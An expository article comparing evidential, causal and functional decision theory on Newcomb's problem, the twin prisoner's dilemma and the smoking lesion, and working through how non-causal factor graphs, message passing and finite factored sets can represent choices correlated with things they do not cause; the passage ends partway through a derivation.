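# Non-causal factor graphs in decision-making and acausal reasoning

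## Choices that are correlated with things they do not cause

A factor graph is a diagram of a probability distribution. It has one node for each uncertain quantity and one for each factor, a rule that scores how well the values of a few quantities fit together. A non-causal factor graph records only these scores, and its lines have no arrows, so it does not show which quantities cause which. Factor graphs are standard tools in coding theory and machine learning. They are relevant to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, because in a small family of problems the agent's choice is correlated with something it cannot affect. The usual examples are a prediction made the day before, the choice made by a copy of the agent in another room, and a medical condition that the agent already has or lacks. Philosophers have argued over such problems since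 1969, and the two leading rules of rational choice give opposite advice on them.

### Two ways of supposing an act

Both rules start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the "if" matters with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. If she used the same probability of passing for both acts, not studying would come out better whatever that probability was, because fun improves a pass and a fail alike. That would be a mistake, because studying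 changes her chances. If her probability of passing is 0.9 when she studies and 0.2 when she does not, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of −0.6.

A student deciding whether to study can ignore the difference between evidence and cause, because studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing. In other cases, an event is evidence for something it does not cause. A low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. Probabilistic models therefore represent observing the reading and setting it with different operations, called conditioning and intervention.

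*Conditioning* on an act means keeping only the cases in which the agent performs it and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. In symbols, P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), where P(a) must be above zero.

*Intervening* on an act means setting it from outside, which overrides whatever normally determines it. The probability of an outcome o when act a is set this way is written P(o | do(a)). Intervention requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The graph gives the probability of a whole situation as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes intervening on a variable as deleting that variable's own term from the product and keeping the rest. This can change the probabilities of the variable's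 effects, but not those of its causes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that conditions:

choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a]

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that intervenes:

choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

Here A is the agent's act, U is her utility and E is the expected value. Both rules also condition on anything she has observed before choosing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes CDT as the modern academic standard. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both rules. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed.

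The two formulas require different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an EDT agent could estimate her probabilities by watching similar people face the same choice. A CDT agent would in principle want a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the acts. The experimenter would have to be outside the situation so that nobody in it could foresee the assignments.

### Newcomb's problem

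The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. The predictor is right with probability 0.99, and the agent knows all of this.

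*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states conditions that most versions of Newcomb's problem leave implicit. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent has ample time to think afterwards. She plays once and cares only about the money. Nothing she knows about herself changes the probability that the prediction matches her act. The predictor must also be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, which an overall success rate does not guarantee. Suppose that 99 of every 100 participants took both boxes. A predictor who always guessed "both" would be right 99% of the time, but the opaque box would be empty for everyone, including the people who took only that box.

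With the accuracy at 0.99 for each act, conditioning gives:

E[U | one-box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E[U | two-box] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than chance. If its accuracy is r, the expected payoff is 1,000,000 × r for one-boxing and 1,000,000 × (1 − r) + 1,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better when r exceeds 0.5005.

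Intervening on the act does not change the contents of the box. Let q be the probability, before the agent chooses, that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

People who favour one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* records a reply from defenders of two-boxing. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a better pair of options, even though they then took the worse option in that pair. The textbook also argues that a friend who could see into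 the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would tell her to take both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty, and that she knows this without asking.

The advice argument is hard to dismiss, because the agent already knows what a better-informed person would tell her. The comparison with air travel is weaker. It shows that a correlation between an act and wealth need not be a reason for the act, but the two sides dispute whether this particular correlation is one. Neal sides with CDT and divides the problem by how the predictor works. A predictor who relies on statistical patterns in people's histories could exist today, and he recommends taking both boxes against such a predictor. Near-perfect prediction, he argues, would require a simulation of the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. CDT then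 also favours taking one box, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's own payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

The other player faces the same payoffs with the roles exchanged. In the twin version, she is a psychological duplicate of the agent, and both know they reason the same way from the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate.

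If the twin is an exact copy, the two choices always match. An EDT agent expects 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so she cooperates. A CDT agent treats the probability q that the twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is worth 1 + q more for any q, so she defects. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, while two EDT agents would get 3 each.

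EDT can recommend cooperating even when the other player resembles the agent less closely, though it requires a stronger correlation than in Newcomb's problem. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5 − 4r, so EDT recommends cooperating when r exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. When r is 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 1.8.

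David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, and the payoffs support his claim. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and defecting adds a smaller gain whatever the twin has done. Many people nevertheless find cooperation with an exact twin easier to accept than one-boxing, perhaps because no predictor is handing out rewards. The case also shows an awkward feature of intervention. When the CDT agent calculates the value of defecting, she gives weight to an outcome worth 5, in which she defects and her twin cooperates, although this outcome cannot occur with an exact twin. A defender of CDT can reply that the agent still does not cause her twin's choice, and that it would be a mistake to take credit for it.

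### The smoking lesion

The third case usually counts against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and it resembles a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, when evidence linking smoking to cancer became widely known. In the problem, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and, separately, cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke.

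Suppose a person has the lesion with probability 0.2. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.8 and get cancer with probability 0.9. People without it smoke with probability 0.2 and get cancer with probability 0.1. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100.

To condition on smoking, take the share of all people who have the lesion and smoke, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the share who lack it and smoke, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two shares are equal, so a smoker has the lesion with probability 0.5, and her probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Among people who refrain, 0.04 of the population have the lesion and 0.64 do not. The probability of the lesion falls to about 0.059 and that of cancer to about 0.147. Hence:

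E[U | smoke] = 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40

E[U | refrain] = −100 × 0.147 = −14.7

An EDT agent who uses these figures refrains from smoking. CDT treats each act as an intervention, which leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.2. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether or not the agent smokes. Under CDT, the expected utility of smoking is 10 − 26 = −16 and that of refraining is −26. The difference is the 10 she gets from smoking itself, so the CDT agent smokes.

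Most people side with CDT here. Giving up a pleasure does not remove a lesion, and the EDT agent seems to give up the pleasure only to get good news about herself. Some versions of EDT avoid this result, for instance by supposing that the agent has already noticed her craving, so that her choice adds no further evidence about the lesion. The objection therefore applies to EDT only when the choice itself is evidence of the lesion.

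### What "acausal" means

Reasoning is acausal when it relies on a dependence between choices, or between a choice and a prediction of it, where the present choice does not cause the other choice or the prediction. The dependence can still have a causal history. The twins may resemble each other because somebody copied one from the other, and a predictor may have studied the agent closely. Writers also apply the term to cooperation at a distance. In acausal trade, as the online entry *Acausal Trade* defines it, each of two agents gains by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other and have no direct evidence that the other exists.

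The smoking lesion serves as a control for the other cases. Here too the act is correlated with something it does not cause, but a lesion makes no choices or predictions. If correlation alone justifies one-boxing, it seems to justify not smoking as well, and if the absence of a causal path justifies smoking, it seems to justify taking both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a consistent agent must accept one of these pairs of choices. An FDT agent accepts neither pair, since she one-boxes, cooperates with her twin and smokes.

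In defence of that combination, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who can sign two binding contracts in advance. One commits her to one-boxing, and she can sign it before the predictor makes its prediction; the other commits her not to smoke. She would sign the first, because doing so causes the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. A defender of two-boxing can grant all of this and still deny that an agent who signed nothing should act as though she had. But the contracts show a difference between a predictor and a lesion that a table of correlations does not capture.

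### Why draw the problems without arrows

The usual diagrams for such problems use arrows, which are poorly suited to showing correlation without causation. When MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a simple network, they run an arrow from the decision to the prediction and label it non-causal. They note that reversing the arrow would not make it causal, since changing the prediction would not change the decision either. To give every arrow a causal meaning, they add a variable for the agent's predisposition, which influences both the decision and the prediction. A factor graph can represent the match between decision and prediction without an arrow.

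"Non-causal factor graph" is not an established term in writing about decisions, and no single founding text defines such a framework. The ideas behind it come from separate literatures. Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) build an agent that plans a robot's movements under uncertainty by passing messages on a factor graph, but their problem involves no predictor or twin. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) combines causality with game theory and uses directed diagrams throughout.

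Two informal online proposals come closer to a factor-graph treatment. *ACDT* keeps the causal graph and allows extra "acausal" arrows on it. *postCDT* gives the twins' two acts a common effect, a node worth 1 when the acts agree and 0 otherwise, and then fixes that node at 1. The acts become correlated although neither causes the other, and an agent who intervenes on her own act now cooperates. Its author thought the proposal poorly motivated and was not excited by it. But fixing the common effect in this way has the same effect as a factor that permits only matching acts, so *postCDT* is the closest forerunner of a treatment without arrows. Applying factor graphs to acausal choice therefore means combining published results about each ingredient with constructions that still need to be justified.

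The question is whether one graph without arrows can represent the predictor, the twin and the lesion together, and what an agent should do once she has it. EDT needs only the probabilities in such a graph. CDT also needs an account of what would happen under intervention, and FDT also needs an account of where else the agent's decision function is running. If a graph without arrows can represent neither, an agent who relies on it alone cannot treat the lesion differently from the predictor.

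## What a non-causal factor graph is

Each factor in a factor graph is a function that takes the values of a few variables (uncertain quantities) and returns a score of zero or more. Lines run only between a factor and the variables it depends on, so any dependence between two variables has to pass through at least one factor.

### Factors and the constant Z

The graph represents a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every complete combination of values. For a combination x, that probability is

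p(x) = (1/Z) × f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × … × fₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ stands for the values of the variables that connect to factor f₁, x₂ for those that connect to f₂, and so on. Z is the sum of the same product over every possible combination:

Z = Σ f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × … × fₖ(xₖ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frey (2012), in *Extending Factor Graphs so as to Unify Directed and Undirected Graphical Models*, treats the constant 1/Z as one more factor.

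Because of this division, a single score has no meaning on its own. If every entry in a factor doubles, Z doubles too and no probability changes, so only the ratios between scores matter. The exception is a score of zero, which rules out a combination whatever the other factors are. A factor whose only values are 0 and 1 is a constraint, and constraints can contradict each other. If one requires two choices to match and another requires them to differ, every product is zero, so Z is zero and the graph defines no distribution.

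Different sets of factors can also produce the same distribution. In one of Frey's examples, the probability of a variable u can go into the factor that joins u to v, into the factor that joins u to x, or into both as a square root. A factor therefore need not correspond to any mechanism in the world.

### Computing probabilities by passing messages

Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor judges people by their temperament. There are three variables: the agent's act a (one-box or two-box), her temperament t (trusting or wary) and the prediction b (one-box or two-box). A factor f(a, t) scores how well the act fits the temperament, and a factor g(t, b) scores how well the prediction fits it. The graph is a chain, a – f – t – g – b, with these illustrative scores:

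| | Trusting | Wary |
|---|---|---|
| **f: act is one-box** | 4 | 1 |
| **f: act is two-box** | 1 | 2 |
| **g: prediction is one-box** | 3 | 1 |
| **g: prediction is two-box** | 1 | 3 |

To find the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, one could list all eight combinations and add up the relevant products. This is easy with three variables, but thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. The sum-product algorithm avoids listing them all by summing over one variable at a time and passing the results along the graph as messages. Each message is a list with one number for each value of a variable.

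Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger published the general rule in 2001, and *Tensor Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2025) restates it. There are two cases:

- The message from a variable to a factor is the product of the messages that the variable has received from its other factors. A variable with no other factors sends a 1 for each of its values.
- To find the message from a factor to a variable, multiply the factor by the messages from its other variables, then sum over the values of those other variables.

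In the chain, the calculation starts at the act and runs towards the prediction. The act has no other factors, so it sends (1, 1) to f. The message from f to the temperament is then 4 + 1 = 5 for trusting and 1 + 2 = 3 for wary. The temperament passes (5, 3) on to g. The message from g to the prediction is

one-box: 3 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 18

two-box: 1 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 14

These add up to 32, which is Z, so the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing is 18/32, or about 0.563. This is a marginal, meaning the probability for one variable with the others summed out. When several factors connect to a variable, its marginal is the product of all the incoming messages, as *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) explains. The products for the variable's values are rescaled if they don't sum to 1.

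Conditioning on the act changes only the starting message. To condition on one-boxing, the act sends (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The temperament then receives (4, 1), and the prediction receives 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 for one-box and 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 for two-box. The conditional probability of a one-box prediction is therefore 13/20 = 0.65. For two-boxing, the same steps give 5 and 7, and a probability of 5/12, or about 0.417.

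These are the conditional probabilities that an EDT agent needs, and calculating them requires no information about what causes what. Messages are steps in the calculation, so they don't have to follow the direction of causation. The message from the act to the temperament probably runs against it, since temperament influences acts and not the reverse.

In the chain, the temperament also screens off the act from the prediction, meaning that once we know the temperament, the act gives no further information about the prediction. If the agent is trusting, a one-box prediction has probability 3/4 whichever act she chooses. We can see the screening off from the graph without any numbers, because the only path from a to b runs through t.

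Message passing gives exact answers on any graph without loops, such as a chain. On graphs with loops, the answers are usually approximate, but they can still be useful. Frey lists error-correcting codes and satisfiability problems among the hard cases where engineers ignored the loops and got breakthrough results.

### Bayesian networks and Markov random fields

Two older kinds of diagram also represent joint distributions. A Bayesian network has the same form as a causal graph, with arrows from parent variables to child variables, but the arrows need not have a causal meaning. The terms in its product are already probabilities, so the product doesn't need to be divided by Z.

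A Markov random field connects variables with lines without arrows. It assigns one function to each maximal clique, a group of variables that all connect to one another and that no other variable could join. Its functions are scores, as in a factor graph, so it generally needs a normalizing constant Z.

Frey compares all three and finds that Bayesian networks suit knowledge about causes, while Markov random fields suit what he calls non-causal relationships. Every diagram of either kind converts into a factor graph with the same factors, but converting back can lose detail. Suppose three agents' choices x, y and z depend on each other in pairs, with a distribution proportional to f(x, y) × g(y, z) × h(x, z). The Markov random field is a triangle, and it would be the same if a single function of all three choices produced the dependence. A factor graph has three factor nodes in the first case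 and one in the second.

This detail can matter for decisions. Suppose the only constraint is that an even number of the three agents cooperate. Then any two of their choices are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

Plain factor graphs have a weakness of their own when two causes share an effect. Let a and b be the independent choices of two strangers, and let s record whether the choices match. A Bayesian network would show a → s ← b, with the distribution P(a) × P(b) × P(s | a, b). Its arrows show that learning a gives no information about b until s is known, at which point we can infer b from a.

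In a plain factor graph, P(s | a, b) becomes a factor with lines to all three variables. A path now runs from a to b through that factor, so the graph no longer guarantees that they are independent. They are still independent here because, for each pair of choices, the factor's entries for "match" and "no match" add up to 1, so summing over s leaves a constant. But the graph would look the same if the entries added up to 3 for matching pairs and 1 for the others, and then a and b would be dependent even with s unknown. Unlike a plain line, an arrow into s indicates that the entries add up to 1.

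To fix this, Frey puts arrows back into the factor graph, from parents to a factor and from the factor to its child. Under his rule, two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks a path. So does a variable or factor where two arrows meet head to head, if it and everything downstream of it are unknown.

With this addition, factor graphs can show patterns of independence that neither older kind of diagram can. His example is a switch m that decides which of two variables, c₀ or c₁, influences a third variable z. If m is known, c₀ and c₁ stay independent even after z is known, because only one of them influences z. A Bayesian network does not show this. A Markov random field does, but it omits the fact that m, c₀ and c₁ are independent before z is known.

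Factor graphs also differ from Bayesian networks in how a change to one factor affects the other variables. In a Bayesian network, a new prediction rule cannot alter the probability of the agent's act, because the prediction is not one of the act's causes. In the Newcomb chain above, the agent takes one box with probability 20/32 = 0.625. If a two-box prediction for a wary agent scores 1 instead of 3, that probability rises to 18/26, or about 0.692, although nothing about the agent has changed. The new score changes Z and, through it, the whole distribution. Someone who wants to model a different predictor therefore cannot just replace one factor and keep the rest.

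### Two meanings of "non-causal"

So far, "non-causal" has meant making no claim about the direction of influence or the effect of intervening. Frey's usage is close to this. He describes a model of a magnetic disk in which plain factors represent the gradual decay of the stored data. In this process, neighbouring spots on the disk depend on each other and neither comes first. Arrows represent the errors that the read/write head adds afterwards.

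In signal processing, "non-causal" has a different meaning. A causal filter computes its output at a given time from inputs up to that time, while a non-causal filter also uses later inputs. For example, a non-causal filter might replace each day's temperature with the average of the temperatures on that day, the day before and the day after. This filter can't run live, but it works well on recorded data, because tomorrow's temperature helps to estimate today's without affecting it.

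The two meanings are independent. A weather model with an arrow from each day to the next is causal in the decision-theory sense, but using it to estimate Tuesday's weather from Wednesday's reading is non-causal filtering. Factor graphs are common in signal processing, so a paper with both "factor graph" and "non-causal" in its title may have nothing to do with acausal choice.

### Four sources of dependence without causation

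Suppose two agents make choices a and b, each either cooperate (C) or defect (D). At least four kinds of situation can make these choices dependent even though neither final choice causes the other. Each reduces to a single factor f(a, b), and with the numbers below, all four produce the same table. The reductions are elementary probability, but treating the four situations as interchangeable sources of one factor is a construction, not a published theory.

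*A common cause.* The same school taught both agents, and it taught either cooperation or defection with equal probability. Call the lesson c. One agent follows it with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.875. To remove the lesson from the graph, sum over it:

f(a, b) = Σ P(c) × P(a | c) × P(b | c)

f(C, C) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4

f(C, D) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.1

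By symmetry, f(D, D) is also 0.4 and f(D, C) is 0.1, so the choices match with probability 0.8. The school is no longer part of the graph.

The smoking lesion reduces in the same way. With the figures given earlier for that problem, summing over the lesion leaves a factor between smoking and cancer:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Smokes** | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Refrains** | 0.10 | 0.58 |

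This table doesn't show that a lesion produced it. A reader with only the table could suppose that smoking causes cancer, or that a doctor predicts who will smoke and poisons them.

Two strangers each choose by tossing a fair coin. An archivist keeps the records of 80% of the pairs whose choices match and 20% of the pairs whose choices differ. Each matching combination occurs and is kept with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and each differing one with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Half of all records are kept, so dividing by 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.1 again. The choices are dependent within the archive, although they have no common cause. Fixing the value of a common effect, here whether the record is kept, is called post-selection.

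An archive is an ordinary case, because somebody chose which records to keep. *postCDT* needs a stranger one, in which the common effect of the twins' acts always turns out the same way even though nobody selects anything. *postCDT* notes that adding hidden common effects can simplify a network, just as adding hidden common causes can, but calls the idea philosophically weird. A reader replying on the same page suggests that the fixed node could represent the requirement that logic is consistent, so that one computation has the same result wherever it runs.

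Two calculators that multiply 17 by 23 perform the same computation, so both show 391. Neither display affects the other, but anyone who sees one knows what the other will show. The factor connecting the two values is an equality constraint, which equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not.

A softer constraint allows for errors. Let c be the output of a decision procedure that both agents run, and suppose someone who has not computed c gives C and D equal probability. One agent always follows c, while a fault reverses the other's act with probability 0.2. Then f(C, C) = 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 and f(C, D) = 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1.

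The arithmetic is the same as for a common cause, but c stands for something different. In the school example, c was the lesson, an event that happened before both choices and could have gone differently. Here c is the output of a procedure, which is a mathematical fact with no date or location, and people dispute whether it makes sense to suppose that it were different.

*Mutual adjustment.* Two neighbours keep revising their choices before a deadline. At each step chance picks one of them, who looks at the other's current choice and matches it with probability 0.8. After many steps the process settles into an equilibrium in which the probability of each combination no longer changes. If m is the probability of a match, then matches must break as often as they form:

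m × 0.2 = (1 − m) × 0.8

so m = 0.8, and the table is 0.4 and 0.1 once more. This source is the closest to ordinary causation, because each neighbour influences the other along the way. But the influence runs in both directions, so no single arrow between the choices would be right. After the deadline neither final choice can alter the other.

A graph that contains only a and b is the same in all four situations, because it records how strong the dependence is but not where it came from. This helps an agent who only wants to estimate the other's choice from her own, since she doesn't need to know the source. To predict what would happen if somebody overrode her choice, she would need information that the graph lacks.

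### The twin dilemma as a coupling

A coupling is a factor that makes some pairs of values more probable than others. For the twin prisoner's dilemma a single number w is enough:

f(a, b) = w if a and b match, and 1 if they differ

There are two ways to match and two ways to differ, so Z = 2w + 2. The probability of a match is

2w / (2w + 2) = w / (1 + w)

The tables of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to w = 4, because only the ratio of the scores matters. If w is 1, the choices are independent. As w grows without limit, the coupling approaches an equality constraint. A value below 1 describes agents who tend to differ. For example, with w = 1/4, they match with probability 0.2.

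The same factor can connect an act to a prediction, with w = 99 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The break-even points calculated earlier for EDT can also be expressed as values of w.

| w | Probability of a match | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Independent choices |
| 1.002 | 0.5005 | Break-even for one-boxing |
| 2.5 | 0.714 | Break-even for cooperating with a twin |
| 4 | 0.8 | The four sources above |
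| 99 | 0.99 | The usual predictor in Newcomb's problem |
| No limit | 1 | Exact twin |

The formula w/(1 + w) holds only if nothing else favours one choice over the other. Suppose each agent also leans towards cooperation, represented by a separate factor of 3 for C and 1 for D. With w = 4, the four products are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 3 for each of the mixed outcomes. The probability of a match rises from 0.8 to 40/46, or about 0.87.

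More importantly, the probability of a match now depends on what the agent does. If she cooperates, the other agent matches her with probability 36/39, or about 0.92. If she defects, the probability is 4/7, or about 0.57. Neal's condition that a predictor must be equally accurate for both acts therefore fails, although the coupling treats the two acts alike. The overall rate at which two agents agree reflects both their coupling and their separate leanings.

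The coupling can still be recovered from the probabilities. Multiply the two matching entries, divide by the product of the two differing entries, and take the square root:

√[(36 × 4) / (3 × 3)] = √16 = 4

The leanings cancel out, whatever their size, so w measures the dependence better than the rate of agreement does, at least for two agents with two options each.

### Telling the sources apart

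The four sources give the same table for a and b alone, but they can come apart when the graph includes more variables. Let u be a private influence on the first agent's choice, such as her mood that morning, and let v be a private influence on the second agent's choice. Neither agent knows the other's mood, and the two moods arise independently. The sources then imply different patterns of independence:

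| Source | Are u and v independent? | Are u and b independent given v? | Are u and b independent given a and v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common cause** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Fixed common effect** | No | No | Yes |
| **Mutual adjustment** | Yes | No | Yes |

"No" means that they are dependent in general, though the dependence could cancel out for particular numbers. A shared computation with local faults has the same pattern as a common cause, so these variables are not enough to tell the two apart.

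The pattern for a common cause is the least obvious. The first agent's mood is no evidence about the second agent's choice until the first agent's choice is known. Suppose the first agent cooperates in a foul mood. The mood makes it less likely that she cooperated because of how she felt that day, so the school probably taught cooperation, and the second agent probably cooperated too.

The last row of the table describes a chain graph, a diagram that may contain both arrows and plain lines. In the notation used here, it is u → a – b ← v. The line between a and b represents the mutual adjustment, and the arrows represent the private influences. Frey writes out the distribution of this graph as a product of six factors:

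P(u) × P(v) × f(u, a) × g(v, b) × h(a, b) × n(u, v)

The factor h(a, b) is the coupling. The last factor is a normalising term that makes the probabilities of a and b add up to 1 for each pair of private influences:

n(u, v) = 1 / Σ f(u, a) × g(v, b) × h(a, b)

where the sum runs over a and b. Without n(u, v), the remaining five factors describe post-selection instead.

To see how much the normalising term matters, suppose u and v are each equally likely to favour C or D, and that without a coupling each agent would follow her mood with probability 0.9. The choices would then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if the moods agree, and 0.18 if they disagree. If we add a coupling with w = 4 but leave out the normalising term, the total weight is 4 × 0.82 + 0.18 = 3.46 when the moods agree and 4 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.54 when they disagree. The moods now agree with probability 3.46/5, or about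 0.69. With the normalising term, this probability stays at 0.5.

This fits common sense. An archive that mostly keeps pairs who chose alike will contain many pairs who were in the same mood. But when neighbours talk until they settle on a choice, their talking has no effect on the moods they woke up in.

Therefore, only a coupling's relations to other variables can provide evidence of its source. Summing out the moods, the school and the archive to get a simple graph removes that evidence.

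### Finite factored sets

Finite factored sets have a similar name but a different purpose. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) uses them to try to work out which variables come before which others, given only facts about independence. He builds on Judea Pearl's method for inferring causal relationships from statistical data. Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, while Garrabrant starts from a set of possible outcomes and considers every way of dividing it into variables.

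In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, Garrabrant says his main complaint about Pearl's framework is that it does not work well with abstraction. He has in mind models of agents making choices, possibly of the kind that arise in decision theory.

A factor in a factor graph is a function that scores combinations of values, but a factor in a factored set is a variable, which Garrabrant defines as a way of sorting the outcomes into groups. A set of these variables is a factorisation if choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome.

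The twin dilemma has four outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD. One factorisation consists of the first agent's choice and the second agent's choice. Another consists of the first agent's choice and a variable for whether the choices match, since the two together determine the outcome. A third consists of the second agent's choice and the matching variable. The only other factorisation is the trivial one, a single variable that puts every outcome in its own group.

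Garrabrant requires the factors to be independent in any probability distribution on the factored set. A factor graph has no such requirement, and the purpose of a coupling is to make variables dependent. He defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable is strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. For example, if the factors are a and the match, the history of a contains only a and the history of b contains both factors, so a is strictly before b.

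He also shows that this order can follow from data. Take two bits, and suppose that the first bit is independent of whether the bits are equal, and that they are sometimes equal and sometimes not. In every factored set that fits these facts, the first bit comes strictly before the second. The proof is short:

1. The second bit and the equality variable together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history is in the history of at least one of them.
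2. The first bit and the equality variable are independent, so their histories share no factor. The first bit's history must therefore lie entirely within the second bit's.
3. By the same reasoning, the history of the equality variable also lies within the second bit's history. It is not empty, so the second bit's history is strictly larger than the first bit's.

The same argument applies to the coupling. With w = 4 and no leanings, the choices match with probability 0.8 whether the first agent cooperates or defects, so her choice is independent of the match. By Garrabrant's argument, her choice is strictly before the other agent's. But the coupling is symmetric, so the other agent's choice is also strictly before hers. These orders contradict each other, so no factored set fits if both independences reflect the structure of the situation rather than accidents of the numbers. If both agents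 lean towards cooperation, as in the example with w = 4 above, neither choice is independent of the match, so the argument does not apply and gives no order for the twins' choices in this case either.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent chooses, and the agent takes one box with probability 0.75. Whether the prediction is correct is then independent of her act but not of the prediction itself. The argument therefore puts the act strictly before the prediction, although the predictor filled the boxes a day earlier. This is less paradoxical on another reading that Garrabrant suggests, in which "before" means that one concept is more basic than another and the second can be computed from the first. In this model, the prediction is a copy of the act with occasional errors. That describes the probabilities correctly, but the result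 is not a claim about clock time or about what the agent can affect.

If the two agents are exact twins, only CC and DD remain possible. A set of two outcomes has only the trivial factorisation, and the agents' choices divide those outcomes in the same way. The choices are therefore one variable in this framework, and neither comes first.

Garrabrant suggests a possible extension to his framework, a filter that lets only some outcomes through, which amounts to post-selection. This would accommodate the imperfect twin, because the two choices could be independent factors, as the framework requires, and the filter could keep a matching pair four times as often as a differing pair.

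## Choosing by conditioning on one's own act

The simplest way to choose on a factor graph is to fix an act, pass messages and calculate how good the outcome would be on average. The agent does this for each act open to her and takes the one with the highest result. For an act a, the calculation has three steps:

1. Clamp the act. Its starting message has a 1 for a and a 0 for every other act.
2. Pass messages until they reach x, the variable her utility depends on, and rescale the numbers there so that they sum to 1.
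3. Multiply the probability of each value of x by the utility of that value combined with a, and add the products.

Step 2 gives P(x | a), so step 3 gives

Σ P(x | a) × U(a, x) = E[U | A = a]

This is the quantity that EDT maximises, so an agent who chooses this way follows EDT, wherever the factors came from.

In the temperament version of Newcomb's problem, the probability of a one-box prediction computed from the messages is 0.65 if the agent takes one box and about 0.417 if she takes both. One-boxing is therefore worth an expected $650,000 and two-boxing about $417,667, so she takes one box.

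The rule only requires the model to represent associations. MacDermott and colleagues place EDT on the first rung of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which covers association but not intervention. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this limited requirement as an advantage, because probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still dispute what causal influence is.

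### A bias towards one act cancels

Suppose the agent already leans towards taking both boxes. A factor h(a) that connects only to the act can represent this bias. Let g(a, x) be the product of all the other factors, with every variable except a and x summed out. Then

p(a, x) = h(a) × g(a, x) / Z

To condition on a, divide by the sum over all values x′ of the other variable:

P(x | a) = h(a) × g(a, x) / Σ h(a) × g(a, x′) = g(a, x) / Σ g(a, x′)

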